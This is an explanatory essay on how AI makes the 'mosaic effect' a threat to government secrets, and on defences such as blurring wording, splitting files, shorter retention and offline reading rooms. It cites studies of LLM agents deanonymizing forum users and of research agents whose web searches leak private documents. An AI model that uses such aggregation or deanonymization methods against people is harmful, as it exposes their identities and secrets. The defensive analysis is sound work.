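Even if a document is locked in a safe, someone may be able to learn the same fact from other sources. The mosaic effect occurs when small pieces of information reveal more together than they do separately. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of unclassified weapons-test reports on 30 July 2026 because it feared that adversaries could use AI to turn scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

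The best evidence that AI can do this kind of assembly comes from research on identifying people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a description of each person and had it search the web. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

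People who link to their own LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, so an undercover officer would be harder to find. When Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews, it identified about nine. A skilled human investigator would also have recognised the clues, and the main change is the price. At $4 each, a foreign service could check 100,000 accounts for $400,000. Ko, Jeong and colleagues found a smaller improvement on an older problem, identifying people from anonymised film ratings (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026). With the fewest clues, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, against 56.0% for a conventional matching method.

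Companies also sell this kind of analysis of military forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026) describes MizarVision, a Hangzhou company that uses AI to analyse satellite images and other data. Before the American strikes on Iran, images attributed to it showed two aircraft carrier groups in transit and the types of aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In May the State Department sanctioned the company for publishing such images (*Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks*, 2026).

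American officials and experts disagree about how dangerous these companies are. Some of the companies' claims, such as one firm's supposed recording of stealth bombers talking to each other, look like advertising. China seems to have been surprised by the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, although MizarVision says it had tracked the build-up for months. Asia Times notes that public evidence doesn't settle whether MizarVision's pictures helped Iran aim. But moving the carriers' orders from SIPRNet to a safe would not have hidden the carriers. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, some companies can photograph the whole globe every day in enough detail to show objects half a metre across.

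Under the rule, taking a file offline is worth less when an adversary may work out its secret anyway. If there is an 80% chance of that for File A, a safe can prevent only a fifth of the expected harm. The loss avoided falls from $7.5 million to $1.5 million, and the break-even point falls from 250 readers to 50.

AI can't necessarily work out everything, though. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, invented 16 companies, gave each a public record and a set of private facts, and asked 128 questions about the private facts. Six systems, four of them language models, tried to answer from the public records. For 56 of the questions, no system ever gave the right answer, and always guessing the most common answer would have produced most of each system's score. The cases were small and artificial, but they suggest testing a secret before paying for a safe to protect it. An agency can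 give a model the open material and see whether it finds the secret, and whether it does better than a guess.

The agency should run this check on an isolated machine, using open material it has downloaded in bulk, because an AI agent that searched the web for clues to File A might reveal what is in File A. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tested AI research agents that combined private company documents with web searches, and found that someone watching the searches could often piece together the private information. Training the agents only to do better research made the leaks worse.

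### Withdrawing and blurring open information

Taking back published information rarely works. POGO, a watchdog group, found in August that the Pentagon had removed the links to its test reports but left many of the reports at their old addresses. POGO then published its own collection of the reports. Any serious adversary had probably downloaded the reports years earlier.

The withdrawal also weakened oversight, because Congress uses the reports to decide which weapons to fund, and troops may depend on someone noticing a fault. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that two members of Congress demanded an explanation. The Pentagon had already cut the testing office's staff from 126 to 30, so critics suspected that it wanted less scrutiny. There is a real risk that AI could piece the reports together, but officials could also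 use that risk as an excuse to hide a weapon that doesn't work.

Vaguer wording is often better for new reports. In Al Ameen's experiment, none of the four language models could recover a fact that depended on a single statement after that statement was replaced with a true but less precise one. Replacement also took 40% less editing than deletion. Testers could report to Congress that a radar performs poorly in heavy rain without giving the rainfall at which it fails.

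Another option is to classify the compilation and leave its parts public. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter from the early 1990s, argues that this wastes money when an adversary can gather the same facts, and makes staff take other markings less seriously. It mentions a puzzle about 500 missile silos: if the location of one is unclassified and the full list is secret, how should a list of 23 locations be marked, or one of 499? The argument is stronger now that an AI agent can gather the facts for a few dollars. Locking up the list is pointless if all 500 locations are public, so the agency has to protect some of the locations.

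### Between the network and the safe

An agency can also choose an option between a large network and paper in a safe, such as a smaller network at one site. File C, another invented example, has 400 readers and would do $100 million of harm if stolen, with the same risks and lost hours as File A. Paper would avoid $1.5 million of expected losses a year but cost $12 million. A smaller network might halve the online risk to 1%, which would avoid $1 million a year. If each reader loses only ten hours a year and the network costs $200,000 a year to run, the total cost, including readers' time, is $800,000. The smaller network is then narrowly worth having, but paper would cost far more than it saved. This assumes that all the readers work at the same site, since a link to a second site would bring back some of the risk.

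**Shorter online retention** limits what an intruder finds. An office that receives 1,000 reports a year has 10,000 online if it keeps them there for ten years, but only 2,000 if it keeps them there for two. Agencies can't simply destroy the older files, because American law requires them to follow approved schedules for government records, but they can move them to discs in a safe. This often disrupts little work because few people read old files. A file that 300 people use can fail the rule, then pass five years later when only six still need it. The gain is smaller if copies remain in old emails and backups.

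Splitting a file works well when most of the harm comes from a small part of it. The assessment of the foreign port could stay on the network with a code name in place of the human source's name, while three people keep the real name in a safe. The Department of Energy follows the principle that when a secret is divided, at least one key piece must stay classified so that an adversary cannot reconstruct the whole from unclassified pieces.

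The remaining text can still reveal what was removed. A report that describes a meeting of four people narrows the source to those four, even if it uses a code name. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, warned that language models are well suited to guessing the words under the black boxes in released documents, partly because a box shows how long the hidden words are, but offered no test of how well this works. The suggested remedy is to replace the hidden words with a short general description in brackets, which doesn't reveal their length. This is easy to do and would also suit split files.

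For a short secret such as a code or an encryption key, arithmetic can make each piece useless by itself. To split the code 482, an official picks a random number from 000 to 999, say 917, and puts it in one safe. The second safe holds 565, because

917 + 565 = 1,482,

and the last three digits are the code. Someone who steals either number learns nothing, since every code from 000 to 999 remains equally likely. If a thief has a 0.5% chance of getting into each safe and the two are independent, the chance of getting both numbers is 0.0025%. The drawback is that a fire in either safe destroys the code.

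A standalone reading room restores some of the functions that readers lose with paper. Staff leave their phones outside and use computers that have no network connection but can still search thousands of files and even run a small AI model. Suppose that each reader of File A makes 50 visits a year and loses two hours each time. That is 100 hours a year, compared with 200 for paper, so the break-even doubles to 500 readers if the theft risk is the same. The risk will probably be somewhat higher than for paper, because new files arrive on discs that could carry malware.

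**Offline backups** let an organization recover data that an attacker deletes or alters, but they don't keep the data secret. The original stays on the network, where an intruder can still read it, and the backup is one more copy to steal. If an attacker has a 1% chance each year of wiping a database that would cost $200 million to rebuild, a backup that works nine times out of ten saves an expected $1.8 million a year.

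The backup has to be disconnected except while staff are updating it, or an attacker who wipes the original can wipe the backup too. Staff also need to keep several old versions, because if an intruder has been changing target coordinates for a month, last night's backup contains the false ones too. Encrypting the backup and storing the key in a different safe makes it much less useful to a thief, but the office then has to be sure it can find the key when the network fails.
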